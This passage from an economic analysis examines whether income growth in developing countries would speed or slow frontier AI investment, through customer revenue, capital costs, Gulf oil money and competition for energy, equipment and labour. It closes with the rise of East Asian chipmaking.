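### Customers who don't exist yet

AI companies invest for the customers they expect to have, who could include many more people in poor countries than today. Drug companies also look ahead. Acemoglu and Linn concluded that pharmaceutical research responds to market changes 10 to 20 years in advance, partly because a new drug takes so long to reach approval.

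The amounts being invested in AI make sense only as a bet on future sales. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on compute and had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The commitments equal about twelve years of revenue at that pace. If investors expect developing countries' share of AI revenue to double to 10% within a decade, a lasting 10% rise in those countries' incomes would raise the revenue investors expect at that point by 1.5%, twice as much as in the worked example.

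However, investors already expect poor countries to grow. Only growth beyond their forecasts should change their plans, and a charity programme is far too small for them to notice. They also give less weight to distant revenue, so a market that becomes large in 2040 can't justify much spending in 2027. And if powerful AI arrives within a few years, customers who would have appeared later can bring it forward only if companies invest in expectation of them.

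Anthropic's plans may also depend less on the number of its customers than the drug model implies. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as a plan centered on using AI to improve AI, because the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. He also counts $131 billion in cash. Slightly better sales in Africa than expected wouldn't change such a company's research budget much.

### Free users and scarce chips

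Most new users in poor countries would use free plans, at least at first. If a company can't get more chips, it may have to serve these users with chips it had been using for training. AI companies don't seem to publish enough about how they divide their chips to measure this effect, but how it could work can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose a company uses half its chips for training and half for serving users, and users in developing countries take up a fifth of the serving half. A 10% rise in their incomes increases their use by about 7%, so total use grows by 1.4%. If the number of chips is fixed, training loses 1.4% of its chips. Revenue rises by only 0.75% over the same period, so the growth would slow training in the short run.

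The real loss should be smaller, for several reasons. The company can limit free users to a few messages a day or give them a smaller model. India's working day also falls largely during the American night, when chips that serve American users might otherwise stand idle. And the shortage should ease as suppliers build more chips and data centres. Companies could also protect training completely by turning free users away. If they keep serving free users, they presumably expect enough in return from later subscriptions, advertising or a stronger position against rivals.

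### Cheap plans and advertising

India is the main test of whether those returns will come. On 4 November 2025, OpenAI began giving Indian users a free year of ChatGPT Go, which then renews at ₹399 (about $5) a month. The first free years ended only in November 2026, as Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026) explains, so it is too early to know how many users will pay to continue. About seven million Indians paying full price for a year would bring in $430 million, as much as the 10% rise in incomes in the worked example. Getting people to pay at today's incomes could therefore matter as much to AI companies as a few years of economic growth.

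This may be difficult because competition could hold prices down even as incomes rise. *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that some Indian subscribers who tried to cancel in August 2026 were offered three months at ₹99 a month. The offer reportedly appeared to people who said that the price was a problem and that they were switching to Google's Gemini. At ₹99, OpenAI would need about 29 million subscribers to bring in the same $430 million a year. Google and the search company Perplexity have also given away paid plans in India.

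OpenAI reports in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that ChatGPT advertising was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year less than 200 days after its launch, and that the ads help keep the free plan available. In August 2026 the company announced ads in India on both the free plan and the paid Go plan, according to Prokerala's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*. OpenAI can now earn both subscription fees and advertising revenue from Go subscribers there.

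So far, though, advertising brings in $1 billion a year, or about $1 for each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users, and users in poor countries surely bring in less than the average. If advertising grew tenfold to $10 billion a year, developing countries outside China supplied 13% of it ($1.3 billion), and other revenue stayed the same, their share of frontier AI revenue would rise from about 4% to about 5.4%. A 10% rise in their incomes would then add about 0.8% to total revenue if advertising responded to income as strongly as subscriptions do.

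## Would growth in poor countries make capital for AI cheaper or dearer?

AI companies pay for data centres before customers pay to use them, so they depend on other people's savings as well as on sales. Growth in poor countries could make capital cheaper by adding to the world's savings, but it could also make capital dearer, because growing countries have a lot to build. The second effect is probably larger for developing countries outside China while they catch up, but neither seems likely to change AI investment by more than a fraction of a per cent.

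### How AI companies pay for data centres

Until recently, the big technology companies paid for most of their investment out of profits. They now borrow much more, because AI spending has outgrown the cash their businesses bring in. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees describe the shift in *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks.

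Some of the borrowing is in ordinary bonds, and some is from private credit funds, which collect money from large investors and lend it directly to companies. Aldasoro and colleagues put these funds' outstanding loans to AI-related companies at over $200 billion. The average loan was $169 million and lasted 4.7 years, with an interest rate 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark. Technology companies also use data centres that separate companies borrow money to build. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* calls this "shadow borrowing", because most of the debt stays off the technology companies' own balance sheets.

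AI model companies also raise money by selling shares, sometimes to their own suppliers. Quartz (2026) reports that chip makers and cloud companies take stakes in AI companies that then commit to buying chips or computing power. Sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of governments, also buy shares in AI model companies.

The interest rate matters to all of these investors because it sets what they could earn elsewhere. If they can earn 5% a year, $100 of profit due in ten years is worth $61 today. At 6% it is worth $56, or 9% less. The same rise takes only 2% off the value of $100 due in two years. Higher rates therefore reduce the value of a long-term investment in powerful AI more than that of a chip that pays for itself quickly.

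### When poor countries lent to rich ones

A country that saves more than it invests at home lends the difference abroad. This difference is its current-account surplus, and a country that borrows from abroad has a deficit. Economists have generally expected poor countries to borrow, because their workers have few machines and buildings, so adding more should bring high returns.

Developing countries were net borrowers in 1996, with a combined current account deficit of $88 billion, but by 2003 they had a surplus of $205 billion. In *The Global Saving Glut and the U.S. Current Account Deficit* (2005), Bernanke, then a governor of the US central bank, argued that this shift had helped to create a global excess of savings. He thought the excess had raised American share prices in the late 1990s and lowered interest rates after 2000.

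The episode suggests that developing countries can make capital cheaper for American companies, but it is weaker evidence that *growth* in those countries does so. Bernanke's main explanation was a series of financial crises in Asia, Latin America and Russia, after which governments stopped borrowing and built up reserves of foreign money for protection. Rising oil prices also contributed. *Global Imbalances* (Bernanke, 2007) describes the new East Asian lenders as rapidly growing. But Bernanke's 2005 figures count Hong Kong, Korea and Taiwan as developing. All three are now high-income, and they account for $73 billion of the swing, a quarter of the total. China accounts for only $39 billion.

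An older explanation for the US trade deficit was that Americans saved too little. In *Is the U.S. Trade Deficit Caused by a Global Saving Glut?*, the Congressional Research Service (2005) compared this explanation with Bernanke's theory of a saving glut. If Americans had simply wanted to borrow more, interest rates should have risen, but they were low in the early 2000s, which favours Bernanke's theory. William Poole, then head of one of the US central bank's regional branches, accepted in 2005 that the glut had held rates down since 2001. But in remarks that Wrightson quotes, he denied that it explained why long-term rates had stayed flat since early 2004 while short-term rates rose.

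Evidence is mixed on whether faster growth draws foreign capital into poor countries. Gourinchas and Jeanne (2013), in *Capital Flows to Developing Countries*, found that developing countries with faster productivity growth tended, if anything, to attract less foreign capital, which suggests that growth can turn a country into a lender. Alfaro, Kalemli-Ozcan and Volosovych (2014), in *Sovereigns, Upstream Capital Flows, and Global Imbalances*, separated government money from private money and found that private investors favoured fast-growing countries while governments sent capital the other way. The amount of dollars a country chooses to hold in reserve may therefore matter as much as its growth rate.

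### Which developing countries lend now

Most of the developing world borrows. The table uses the regional groups in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). The IMF counts the Gulf states and a few other high-income countries, such as Poland and Chile, as emerging economies.

| Group | Current-account balance in 2025 | Share of the group's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging and developing Asia | +$741 billion | +2.7% |
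| Middle East and Central Asia | +$35 billion | +0.7% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | −$19 billion | −0.9% |
| Emerging and developing Europe | −$75 billion | −1.2% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | −$82 billion | −1.2% |
| All emerging and developing economies | +$601 billion | +1.2% |

China alone accounts for the surplus. According to the IMF's *External Sector Report* (Allen, Caruso Bloeck and colleagues, 2026), it lent 3.8% of its GDP in 2025, which comes to roughly $745 billion. Without China, the group was a net borrower of about $140 billion. Thailand lent 2.8% of its GDP and Malaysia 1.6%, while India borrowed 0.9%, Türkiye 1.9% and Brazil 2.9%.

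Even China's lending is weak evidence that growth makes capital cheaper. Its surplus grew by about $300 billion in 2025, and Allen and colleagues trace the increase since 2023 mainly to falling investment after a housing slump. A recovery in investment could therefore leave less money for other countries. In *Prospects for global imbalances in 2026 and beyond*, Bayoumi and Gagnon (2026) expect China's surplus to increase considerably, although most forecasters expect the world's surpluses and deficits to stabilise or shrink.

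World interest rates, adjusted for inflation, have risen since 2023 despite China's extra lending, because demand for money has grown faster than supply. Allen and colleagues attribute this largely to American budget deficits and investment in technology. The IMF's figures imply that American governments borrowed about $2.1 trillion in 2025, three and a half times the net lending of all emerging and developing economies. A change in American tax policy could easily affect the cost of capital more than several years of faster growth in Africa.

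Savings from abroad can help pay for AI indirectly. When a foreign central bank buys American government bonds, the seller can put the money into a data centre. Similarly, a commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations says Bernanke's argument implies that, without the American budget deficit, foreign savings would have gone into other American assets and pushed interest rates even lower. More of the money now goes directly into shares. Foreigners bought more American shares in 2025, an increase that Allen and colleagues link to the AI boom, and emerging economies' holdings of them have become very large.

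### Roads, factories and homes

Growth produces savings, but it also requires investment, which usually has to come first. Suppose incomes in developing countries outside China rise steadily over ten years until they are 10% higher than they would otherwise have been. At 2024 levels, that is about $2.1 trillion of extra output a year. A fairly ordinary assumption is that each dollar of annual output requires $2.50 worth of roads, factories, homes and machines. These countries would then have to build an extra $5.2 trillion worth over the decade, or about $520 billion a year.

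Over the decade, their extra income averages half of the $2.1 trillion a year it reaches at the end. If they save a quarter of it, they can pay for $260 billion of investment a year themselves and must borrow another $260 billion a year abroad. By the end, their extra savings reach about $520 billion a year, enough to replace 5% of the new roads and factories each year and add another 5%, so the extra borrowing can stop.

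The $260 billion is close to an upper limit. It is almost twice these countries' net borrowing in 2025, and foreign lenders might not lend that much. People might also save more as they grow richer, or growth might come from something that needs little construction, such as better schooling or less malaria. But it is plausible that faster growth would lead these countries to borrow more. Bernanke himself called borrowing the "more natural role" for developing countries and hoped they would return to it.

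### How much would interest rates and AI investment change?

*Secular Drivers of the Global Real Interest Rate* (Rachel and Smith, Bank of England, 2015) attributes roughly 0.25 percentage points of a fall of about 4.5 points in the world's inflation-adjusted interest rate over three decades to extra saving by emerging economies. The $293 billion swing that Bernanke described was about 0.75% of world output in 2003. Together, these figures suggest that extra lending worth 1% of world output lowers the interest rate by about a third of a point. This estimate is very rough because the two sources measure saving differently and cover different periods.

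A change in the interest rate affects AI investment by changing the annual cost of using a chip. If a company borrows at 10% and the chip loses 20% of its value each year, using the chip costs 30% of its price per year. Raising the interest rate by 0.08 percentage points raises that annual cost by only about 0.3%. The table is based on the assumption that AI investment falls by 1% when this cost rises by 1%.

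| A 10% rise in incomes | Change in net lending a year | Change in interest rate | Change in AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| With China, lending rises in proportion | $60 billion more | −0.02 points | +0.06% |
| Without China, borrowing rises in proportion | $14 billion less | +0.004 points | −0.01% |
| Without China, during ten years of building | $260 billion less | +0.08 points | −0.3% |

A 10% rise in incomes outside China might raise AI investment by 0.45% to 0.75% by creating more customers. More expensive capital could cancel between a third and two-thirds of that increase during the building years, or all of it if interest rates are three times as sensitive as assumed here. A $1 billion charity programme is about 2,100 times smaller than this rise in incomes and would have no detectable effect on interest rates.

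AI companies probably respond less to such small changes than the table implies. A company that expects to earn 25% a year from a data centre won't cancel it because a loan costs 10.08% instead of 10%. Only projects that barely break even are at risk. Rivalry may weaken the response further. PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust* describes a study by the BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul in which companies competing for a few dominant positions invest more than they should. AI investment has also soared while interest rates were rising, so rates have clearly not been the main obstacle. But the boom itself helped push rates up, so the fact that both rose together doesn't prove that rates are irrelevant.

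Access to capital may matter more to a company than a small change in its cost. Aldasoro and colleagues note that selling new shares can be slow and expensive when AI valuations are volatile, and that some data-centre projects are too risky for ordinary banks and bond buyers. Investors that can commit billions of dollars and wait years for a return are especially useful in these cases, and several of them are in the Gulf.

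### Oil money from the Gulf

When incomes rise in Asia and Africa, people drive more, fly more and buy more goods made with oil and gas. This raises the income of Gulf exporters, whose state funds invest in AI. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman are all high-income countries by the World Bank's classification, so developing countries contribute to this investment only by buying fuel.

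The best-documented investor is MGX, a technology investment company in Abu Dhabi. The state fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 back it, according to 卜, in *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*. Its main recent deals are these:

- It raised $49 billion for a new fund, as Nagraj reports in *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026). The money is going into OpenAI, Elon Musk's company xAI, chips and data centres, according to Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*.
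- In July 2026, a group including MGX and the American investment firm BlackRock completed its purchase of Aligned Data Centers, an American company, in a deal valuing it at $40 billion. The group promised another $5 billion, according to Rahman (2026), in *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition*.
- In August it helped lead a $5 billion investment in the data and AI software company Databricks, as Combs reports in *UAE's MGX co-leads Databricks strategic funding round* (2026).
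- It made a gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic, which listed its shares in November, according to Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*.

These sums overstate how much oil money is building new AI capacity. Most of the Aligned deal paid the previous owners for data centres that already existed or were under way, although those owners can reinvest the proceeds. The Anthropic gain is a rise in the value of MGX's stake in Anthropic, which gave the company no cash. The $49 billion came partly from investors in North America, Europe and Asia, so some of it is retirement savings from rich countries.

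Gulf savings depend heavily on oil prices, but not only on them. In the IMF's figures, the Middle East and Central Asia had a surplus of $390 billion in 2022, when oil averaged $96 a barrel, and only $35 billion in 2025, when it averaged $68. But in 2018, when the price was almost the same as in 2025, the surplus was $119 billion, so the region now spends or invests more of its income at home. Saudi Arabia had a deficit of 2.6% of GDP in 2025. It can still buy AI shares by borrowing or selling other assets, but extra oil income may go first to its budget and building projects.

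A higher oil price also takes money from importers. Allen and colleagues modelled a jump in energy prices caused by war in the Middle East. Oil exporters saved most of their extra revenue, and their current-account balances improved by more than 6% of GDP. But China's balance worsened by 0.5% of GDP and the euro area's by 1.4%, mostly because households saved less. Some of the new money in Abu Dhabi would therefore replace savings that Chinese and European households could have lent.

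The oil channel also looks small, even on generous assumptions. 卜 reports that MGX planned to invest up to $10 billion a year even before adding the new fund. Suppose all Gulf funds put a total of $50 billion a year into AI, and a 10% rise in developing countries' incomes raises Gulf oil income, and therefore the funds' AI investment, by 10%. The extra $5 billion would equal about 0.7% of what the four biggest technology companies plan to spend in 2026. If half of it buys existing assets and half of the rest replaces money that other investors would have supplied, the net increase is below 0.2% of that planned spending.

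## Would poor countries' demand for energy, equipment and labour help AI or compete with it?

Data centres need many of the things that growing countries need, including power stations, transformers, copper and memory chips. More demand from poor countries would probably slow AI slightly for several years, because suppliers can't expand quickly. Suppliers can expand over ten years, so the effect shrinks to almost nothing. The table shows whether demand for each input is likely to help or slow AI, again assuming that incomes in developing countries other than China rise by 10% over ten years.

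| Input | Over one to three years | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and gas | Almost no effect on American data centres | Slightly dearer gas |
| Gas turbines | Little effect, because most delivery slots are taken | Delays in the early 2030s, then little effect |
| Transformers and copper | Slightly dearer and slower to arrive | Copper still slightly dearer |
| Memory chips | Slightly dearer | Little effect |
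| Solar panels and batteries | Almost no effect | Slightly cheaper |
| Data labelling and chip packaging | Slightly dearer | Possibly cheaper |
| Cheap workers who compete with AI | Slightly more reason to automate | Slightly more reason to automate |

### Electricity is local, but equipment isn't

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, expects the world's electricity use to rise from 28,200 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030. About 80% of the increase will come from emerging and developing economies, according to the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*. China alone will add about 2,600 TWh, which leaves roughly 1,700 TWh for the others, including 570 TWh for India. The world's data centres will add about 465 TWh, rising from 485 TWh to 950 TWh, according to the IEA's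 *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). On these forecasts, developing countries outside China will add nearly four times as much demand as data centres.

Disruption to fuel supplies in 2026 has hardly changed this outlook. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts that global demand will grow by 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027, with Indian demand growing by 7% in 2026. Much of the long-term increase is unrelated to computers. Cooling will account for 40% of the growth in the world's useful energy consumption over the next decade, according to *IEA*, an article by Evans (2026) on the climate news site Carbon Brief.

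An air conditioner in Delhi doesn't take power from a data centre in Virginia, because no cable connects the two grids. But demand in one country can still affect the supply of fuel and electrical equipment in another, because these are traded internationally. Ships carry liquefied natural gas (LNG) between continents, and manufacturers sell turbines, transformers, solar panels and batteries to customers in many countries. Copper sells at close to a single world price.

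The gas market is only partly global, as the 2026 Strait of Hormuz crisis showed. The world temporarily lost nearly 20% of its LNG supply. Wholesale electricity prices in the European Union and Japan rose by more than 30% in a year, but American prices barely changed. The United States produces its own gas and can export only as much as its LNG terminals can handle. When the terminals are full, extra demand in Asia can't draw more gas out of the country. Over ten years, though, that demand can justify new terminals, which would tie American prices more closely to foreign ones.

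Even then, the effect on AI would be small because electricity is a minor cost. The IEA estimates that an advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt of capacity, including its chips. At 70% of capacity, each kilowatt uses about 6,100 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $370 at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a low price for American industry. If the owner must recover a fifth of a $45,000 investment each year, the capital costs $9,000 a year and electricity makes up 4% of the total. A 10% rise in power prices would make the data centre 0.4% more expensive to own and run.

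### Waiting lists for turbines, transformers and memory

Waiting for equipment is a bigger problem than paying for power. The IEA puts the average wait for a transformer at two to three years and the wait for a gas turbine at around five. Turbine orders in 2025 were the highest in 25 years, and buyers outside the United States placed nearly 60% of them. Data centres were a major reason for those foreign orders in only a few countries, such as Ireland and Malaysia. In the United States, only about 10% of the 54 gigawatts (GW) ordered was clearly meant to power data centres directly, although another 24 GW went to states where data centres use a lot of electricity or are growing fast.

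Developing countries are in the same queue for gas turbines as American technology companies. The American manufacturer GE Vernova signed agreements for 21 GW in the first quarter of 2026 with customers in countries including the United States, Vietnam, Mexico and Brazil, according to Industrial Info. By summer its backlog had reached 116 GW and it was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). It shipped only 3 GW in the second quarter while signing agreements for 20 GW more, according to Jaffe (2026). Jaffe gives backlogs of 69 GW for Germany's Siemens Energy and 35 GW for large turbines from Japan's Mitsubishi.

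The three backlogs add up to 220 GW, or about four years of work at the leading makers' combined output of 50 to 60 GW a year. Prices have risen too. A Siemens Energy executive described the market as "supply-constrained rather than demand-constrained", according to S&P Global. Demand was still strong in the autumn, when GE Vernova's orders across all its products were up 96% in a year, according to the German market report *GE Vernova* (2026).

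With a queue this long, a new order from Vietnam can't delay a data centre whose turbines are already due in 2028, but it can delay one whose developer orders a turbine next year and hopes to open in 2031 or 2032. A developer in a hurry can offer more money, though. A data centre that runs on its own gas turbines needs at least 1.3 GW of them for each gigawatt it uses, because some will be out of service at any time. At $2,000 per kilowatt, these cost $2.6 billion, or about 6% of a $45 billion project. Paying double would hurt but probably wouldn't stop the project. A utility in a poor country would find it much harder to pay that much.

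The LNG shortage had a similar outcome. Pakistan and Bangladesh, which depend on imported gas and are very sensitive to its price, had to save fuel and cut electricity use, while richer importers paid more and kept buying. In a shortage of turbines or transformers, AI companies are also more likely to displace buyers in poor countries than the reverse.

Memory chips are also scarce. Their prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, according to the IEA, while stocks fell from almost four months of supply to about three weeks. A new chip factory takes about two years to start production, so the shortage could last until at least late 2027.

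People in poor countries compete with AI for memory mainly by buying phones. If buyers in developing countries outside China get about 600 million phones a year, a 10% increase adds 60 million. At 8 gigabytes each, the extra phones need 480 million gigabytes of memory. A leading AI system will have about 1,000 gigabytes by 2027, in a form that takes three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte. The extra phones would use as much capacity as the memory for 160,000 AI systems. The IEA reports that current memory production can support at most 25 GW of AI servers a year. If each system needs 5 kilowatts, that is five million systems, and the extra phones would use as much capacity as the memory for about 3% of them.

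That 3% is an upper limit on the loss, because AI companies can outbid people who buy $150 phones, and phone makers can raise prices or put in less memory. But AI companies would have to pay a little more for memory, at least until new factories open.

### How much would competition slow AI?

Developing countries outside China probably use 7,000 to 8,000 TWh of electricity a year. If use rises in step with income, a 10% rise in incomes over ten years would raise annual use by about 750 TWh, or 75 TWh each year. World electricity use now grows by about 1,100 TWh a year, and data centres account for 93 TWh of that growth. A rise in incomes that would barely affect AI companies' revenue could therefore add almost as much to electricity demand each year as the growth of all the world's data centres does.

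If gas supplied a quarter of the extra power, these countries would need about 4 GW of additional turbines a year, or 8% of the leading makers' output. Each year of such orders would lengthen the queue by about four weeks if output stayed the same. Some buyers would pay to avoid that delay, so the effect on AI is easier to estimate as a rise in price.

The extra 75 TWh would raise world demand for new power equipment by about 7%. Suppose equipment prices rise by half as much, 3.5%. The IEA expects energy investment, which includes grids, power plants and backup generators, to make up 20% of data-centre investment from 2026 to 2030, so data centres would cost 0.7% more. If AI investment falls by 1% for every 1% rise in cost, the 0.7% fall would cancel most or all of the 0.45% to 0.75% that AI companies would add to their investment because of extra customers in poor countries.

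The actual loss is probably smaller. Chinese factories supply much of the developing world with electrical equipment but sell less to the United States because of tariffs, so many of the extra orders would not reach the companies that supply American data centres. AI companies also seem willing to pay almost any price for power that comes early enough. A reasonable guess is that AI investment would fall by about 0.3% during the tight years, with a range from almost nothing to 0.7%.

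A charity programme that raised incomes by $1 billion would increase electricity use by about 0.36 TWh, which is what the world's data centres use in six and a half hours. To match China's present electricity use, India would need nearly 8,000 TWh more a year, about 16 times as much as all data centres used in 2025. If that happened quickly, the competition for equipment could be severe. But India would be unlikely to reach that level without making much of the equipment itself, and it might then export some.

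### When bigger orders make things cheaper

Turbine makers are already expanding. GE Vernova plans to go from 20 GW a year in mid-2026 to 24 GW by 2028, and Siemens Energy from 17 GW in 2024 to 30 GW by around 2030. Both plan to expand largely within existing factories, because years of weak orders before the boom have made them cautious. Steady orders from countries such as Brazil and Vietnam could make a larger expansion less risky, since those countries would still need electricity if the AI boom ended.

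Larger orders can also lower costs permanently. For many manufactured goods, cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles, a pattern called a learning curve. Workers and engineers find faster methods, factories get bigger and machines waste less material. For solar panels the fall has been about 20% per doubling, so

new cost = old cost × 0.8^(number of doublings)

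The world has installed roughly 3,000 GW of solar panels. If a panel now costs 10 cents per watt, it would cost 8 cents after the total reaches 6,000 GW and 6.4 cents after it reaches 12,000 GW. Each doubling takes more panels than the last, so an order of a given size lowers the cost by less as the total grows.

If the world installs 600 GW of solar panels a year for the next ten years, the total triples to 9,000 GW, which is 1.58 doublings, and panels become about 30% cheaper. Growth in poor countries would add little to that fall. If solar supplies half of the extra 75 TWh a year that comes with higher incomes outside China, the world needs about 25 GW more panels a year, and the total reaches 9,250 GW. That adds 0.04 of a doubling and makes panels a further 0.9% cheaper.

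Very little of this saving would reach an American data centre. Panels make up perhaps a third of the cost of an American solar farm, and the rest is land, labour, wiring and the grid connection, so the farm would become about 0.3% cheaper. If solar farms supplied a third of a data centre's power, and power is 4% of the data centre's annual cost, its annual cost would fall by about 0.004%.

Trade barriers could reduce even that benefit. Tariffs have kept solar panels in the United States at more than twice the world price. American buyers still benefit from a fall in the world price if the tariff is a percentage, but if it is high enough to keep foreign panels out, they benefit only if American factories adopt the better machines and methods. Many American data centres also depend on gas, and gas turbines are a mature technology that gets cheaper only slowly with experience. The IEA expects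 gas to provide about 30% of data centres' electricity worldwide by 2030, with most of the new gas capacity for them in the United States.

Batteries are probably more useful to AI than solar panels. The IEA describes a case in which part of a data centre jumped from using 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second, far too fast for a gas turbine to follow. It expects battery storage at data centres, excluding short-term backup units, to grow from about 5 GW to 20–25 GW by 2030. Sales of electric cars, scooters and home batteries in developing countries help manufacturers learn to make such storage more cheaply, though tariffs limit this benefit too.

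### Data labelling and chip packaging

Developing countries also supply AI companies with labour. Workers in countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines label images, mark harmful text and compare models' answers. Developers use the results to train and test their models. Some Kenyan workers have done this work for $2 an hour or less.

Higher wages would raise the cost of this work, but too little to matter to AI companies. If they paid 100,000 full-time workers $2 an hour, they would spend about $400 million a year. A 10% pay rise would add $40 million, compared with the more than $700 billion that the four biggest technology companies expect to invest in 2026.

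AI companies now also need labellers who can check advanced mathematics, write software or judge medical advice. Many people with the training to do this live in rich countries and charge a lot. If growth came with better universities and internet connections, more people in Nairobi and Manila would be able to do this work. Over ten years, this could save AI companies more than higher wages cost them, unless models learn to do most of the checking themselves first.

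Packaging is the last stage of chip production, in which a factory puts the finished silicon into a protective casing and connects it to power and cooling. A shortage of advanced packaging was one of the limits on AI chip production in 2025. Most advanced packaging for AI chips takes place in Taiwan, so wages in Malaysia and Vietnam have little effect on that shortage, even though Malaysia has a large packaging industry, Vietnam has a growing one, and the American chip maker Intel has plants in both.

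Where higher wages do matter, they add little to the cost of a chip because machines do much of the work. If wages were a tenth of packaging costs and packaging a tenth of a chip's cost, a 10% wage rise would make the chip 0.1% more expensive. Reliable electricity and experienced engineers could easily save more than that, since a power cut can stop a production line and ruin the chips on it. Vietnam may compete with a data centre in Texas to buy a turbine, then use it to help power a factory that packages some of that data centre's chips.

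### Does cheap labour slow automation?

One suggestion in the debate over charitable giving is that low-skilled workers compete with AI research. Companies that can hire these workers cheaply through trade or migration have less reason to pay for machines that do the same work, so more trade and migration would slow AI down.

For a single task, access to cheaper labour does reduce the incentive to automate. Suppose an hour of customer support costs $25 in Ohio and $5 in Manila, and an AI system can do the same work for $3. A company that can hire only in Ohio saves $22 an hour by automating, while one that can hire in Manila saves $2 and so would pay much less for better AI.

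There is some historical evidence that scarce labour speeds up automation. In 1964 the United States ended a programme that had brought in Mexican farm workers, and Californian tomato growers switched to harvesting machines within a few years. But inventors had developed the machines before the programme ended. Scarce labour clearly sped up their adoption, but this is weaker evidence that scarce labour speeds up invention.

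The argument also counts against the claim that growth in poor countries slows AI, because growth usually raises wages. If pay in Manila rises by 10%, the support work costs $5.50 and automating it saves $2.50 instead of $2. So a programme that helped Filipinos find jobs abroad might slightly reduce the incentive to automate, while one that raised wages in the Philippines would slightly increase it.

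Either effect is tiny next to what AI companies could earn by automating work in rich countries. Outsourcing firms in India and the Philippines employ perhaps seven or eight million people and pay them around $100 billion a year. If their pay rose by 10%, automating all of their work would be worth another $10 billion a year. High-income countries produce about $68 trillion a year, and roughly half of that goes to workers. Even if AI could do only a third of that work, it could replace about $11 trillion a year in pay, so the extra $10 billion would increase the potential savings from automation by less than 0.1%.

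Low-skilled labour is also a poor substitute for what frontier AI companies are trying to build. Their main targets include programming and scientific research, and more cleaners or farm workers would do little to make that work cheaper. Cheap labour probably matters more to companies that make warehouse robots and harvesting machines. As AI gets cheaper, low wages keep fewer jobs from being automated. If the support system in the example cost 10 cents an hour instead of $3, the company would save money by automating in Manila as well as in Ohio, even if wages in the Philippines had not risen.

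## What does the rise of East Asia show?

South Korea and Taiwan were about as poor in 1960 as much of Africa, and frontier AI now depends on chips from both. China was poorer still in 1980, and its AI companies are now the closest rivals to America's. Their rise is the best historical evidence that growth in poor countries can bring powerful AI sooner. But it took three to six decades, and the countries most likely to follow them would probably develop too late to have much effect on when powerful AI arrives.

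### From poverty to the frontier

The table gives output per person at the exchange rates of the time.

| Country | Starting point | Where it caught up | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | About $160 in 1960, 5% of the US level | Memory chips, by 1992 | 32 |
| Taiwan | About $160 in 1960, 5% of the US level | Advanced processors, around 2018 | 58 |
| China | About $195 in 1980, under 2% of the US level | AI models within months of the best, by 2025 | 45 |

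All three began with foreign technology. In 1976 a Taiwanese state laboratory licensed an ageing chip process from the American company RCA and sent engineers to the United States to learn it. In 1987 Taiwan's government provided about half the money for TSMC, which makes chips that other companies design. Its founder, Morris Chang, had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments. South Korea's Samsung entered the memory chip business in 1983 with a design from the American company Micron, lost money for years, and led the world market within a decade.

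China took a different route. It still can't make the best chips, but its AI companies could buy or rent Nvidia's and train good models on them. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company Huawei is stuck with chipmaking processes of the 5–7 nanometre class, generations that TSMC introduced between 2018 and 2020. A country can therefore get close to the frontier in AI models while six or more years behind in chipmaking.

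These cases don't prove that growth itself caused the chip industries in Taiwan and South Korea. Botswana and Thailand also grew fast for decades, but they supply very little to frontier AI. Taiwan and South Korea had governments that prioritized chips, a large supply of engineers, and American customers and teachers. Those advantages helped produce both the growth and the chips, so a country that grew as fast without them could have much less effect on AI.

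### What the three countries supply now

TSMC had 75% of the contract chipmaking market in the third quarter of 2026, up from 72% a year earlier, according to the market research firm Counterpoint Research. Samsung had 6% and China's SMIC 5%. These figures cover all chips, including cheap ones for cars and washing machines, and TSMC's share of advanced AI processors is higher. Demand for its newest processes and its advanced packaging still exceeds supply, so AI companies' ability to expand depends partly on how fast TSMC expands.

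South Korea's main contribution is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside a processor to feed it data quickly. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of this market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) (the shares are rounded). China's CXMT doesn't appear in the high-bandwidth figures, but its share of the wider market for working memory rose from 4% to 10% in a year. That may help AI indirectly, since the Korean companies can move factory space to high-bandwidth memory if another company supplies the phone makers.

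China supplies models and research more than computing power. DeepSeek has published its models and described many of its training methods in detail, so American companies can copy what works. The six leading Chinese companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That would give them about 9% of the eight companies' combined AI revenue, close to the central guess of 8% used earlier for China's share of world revenue.

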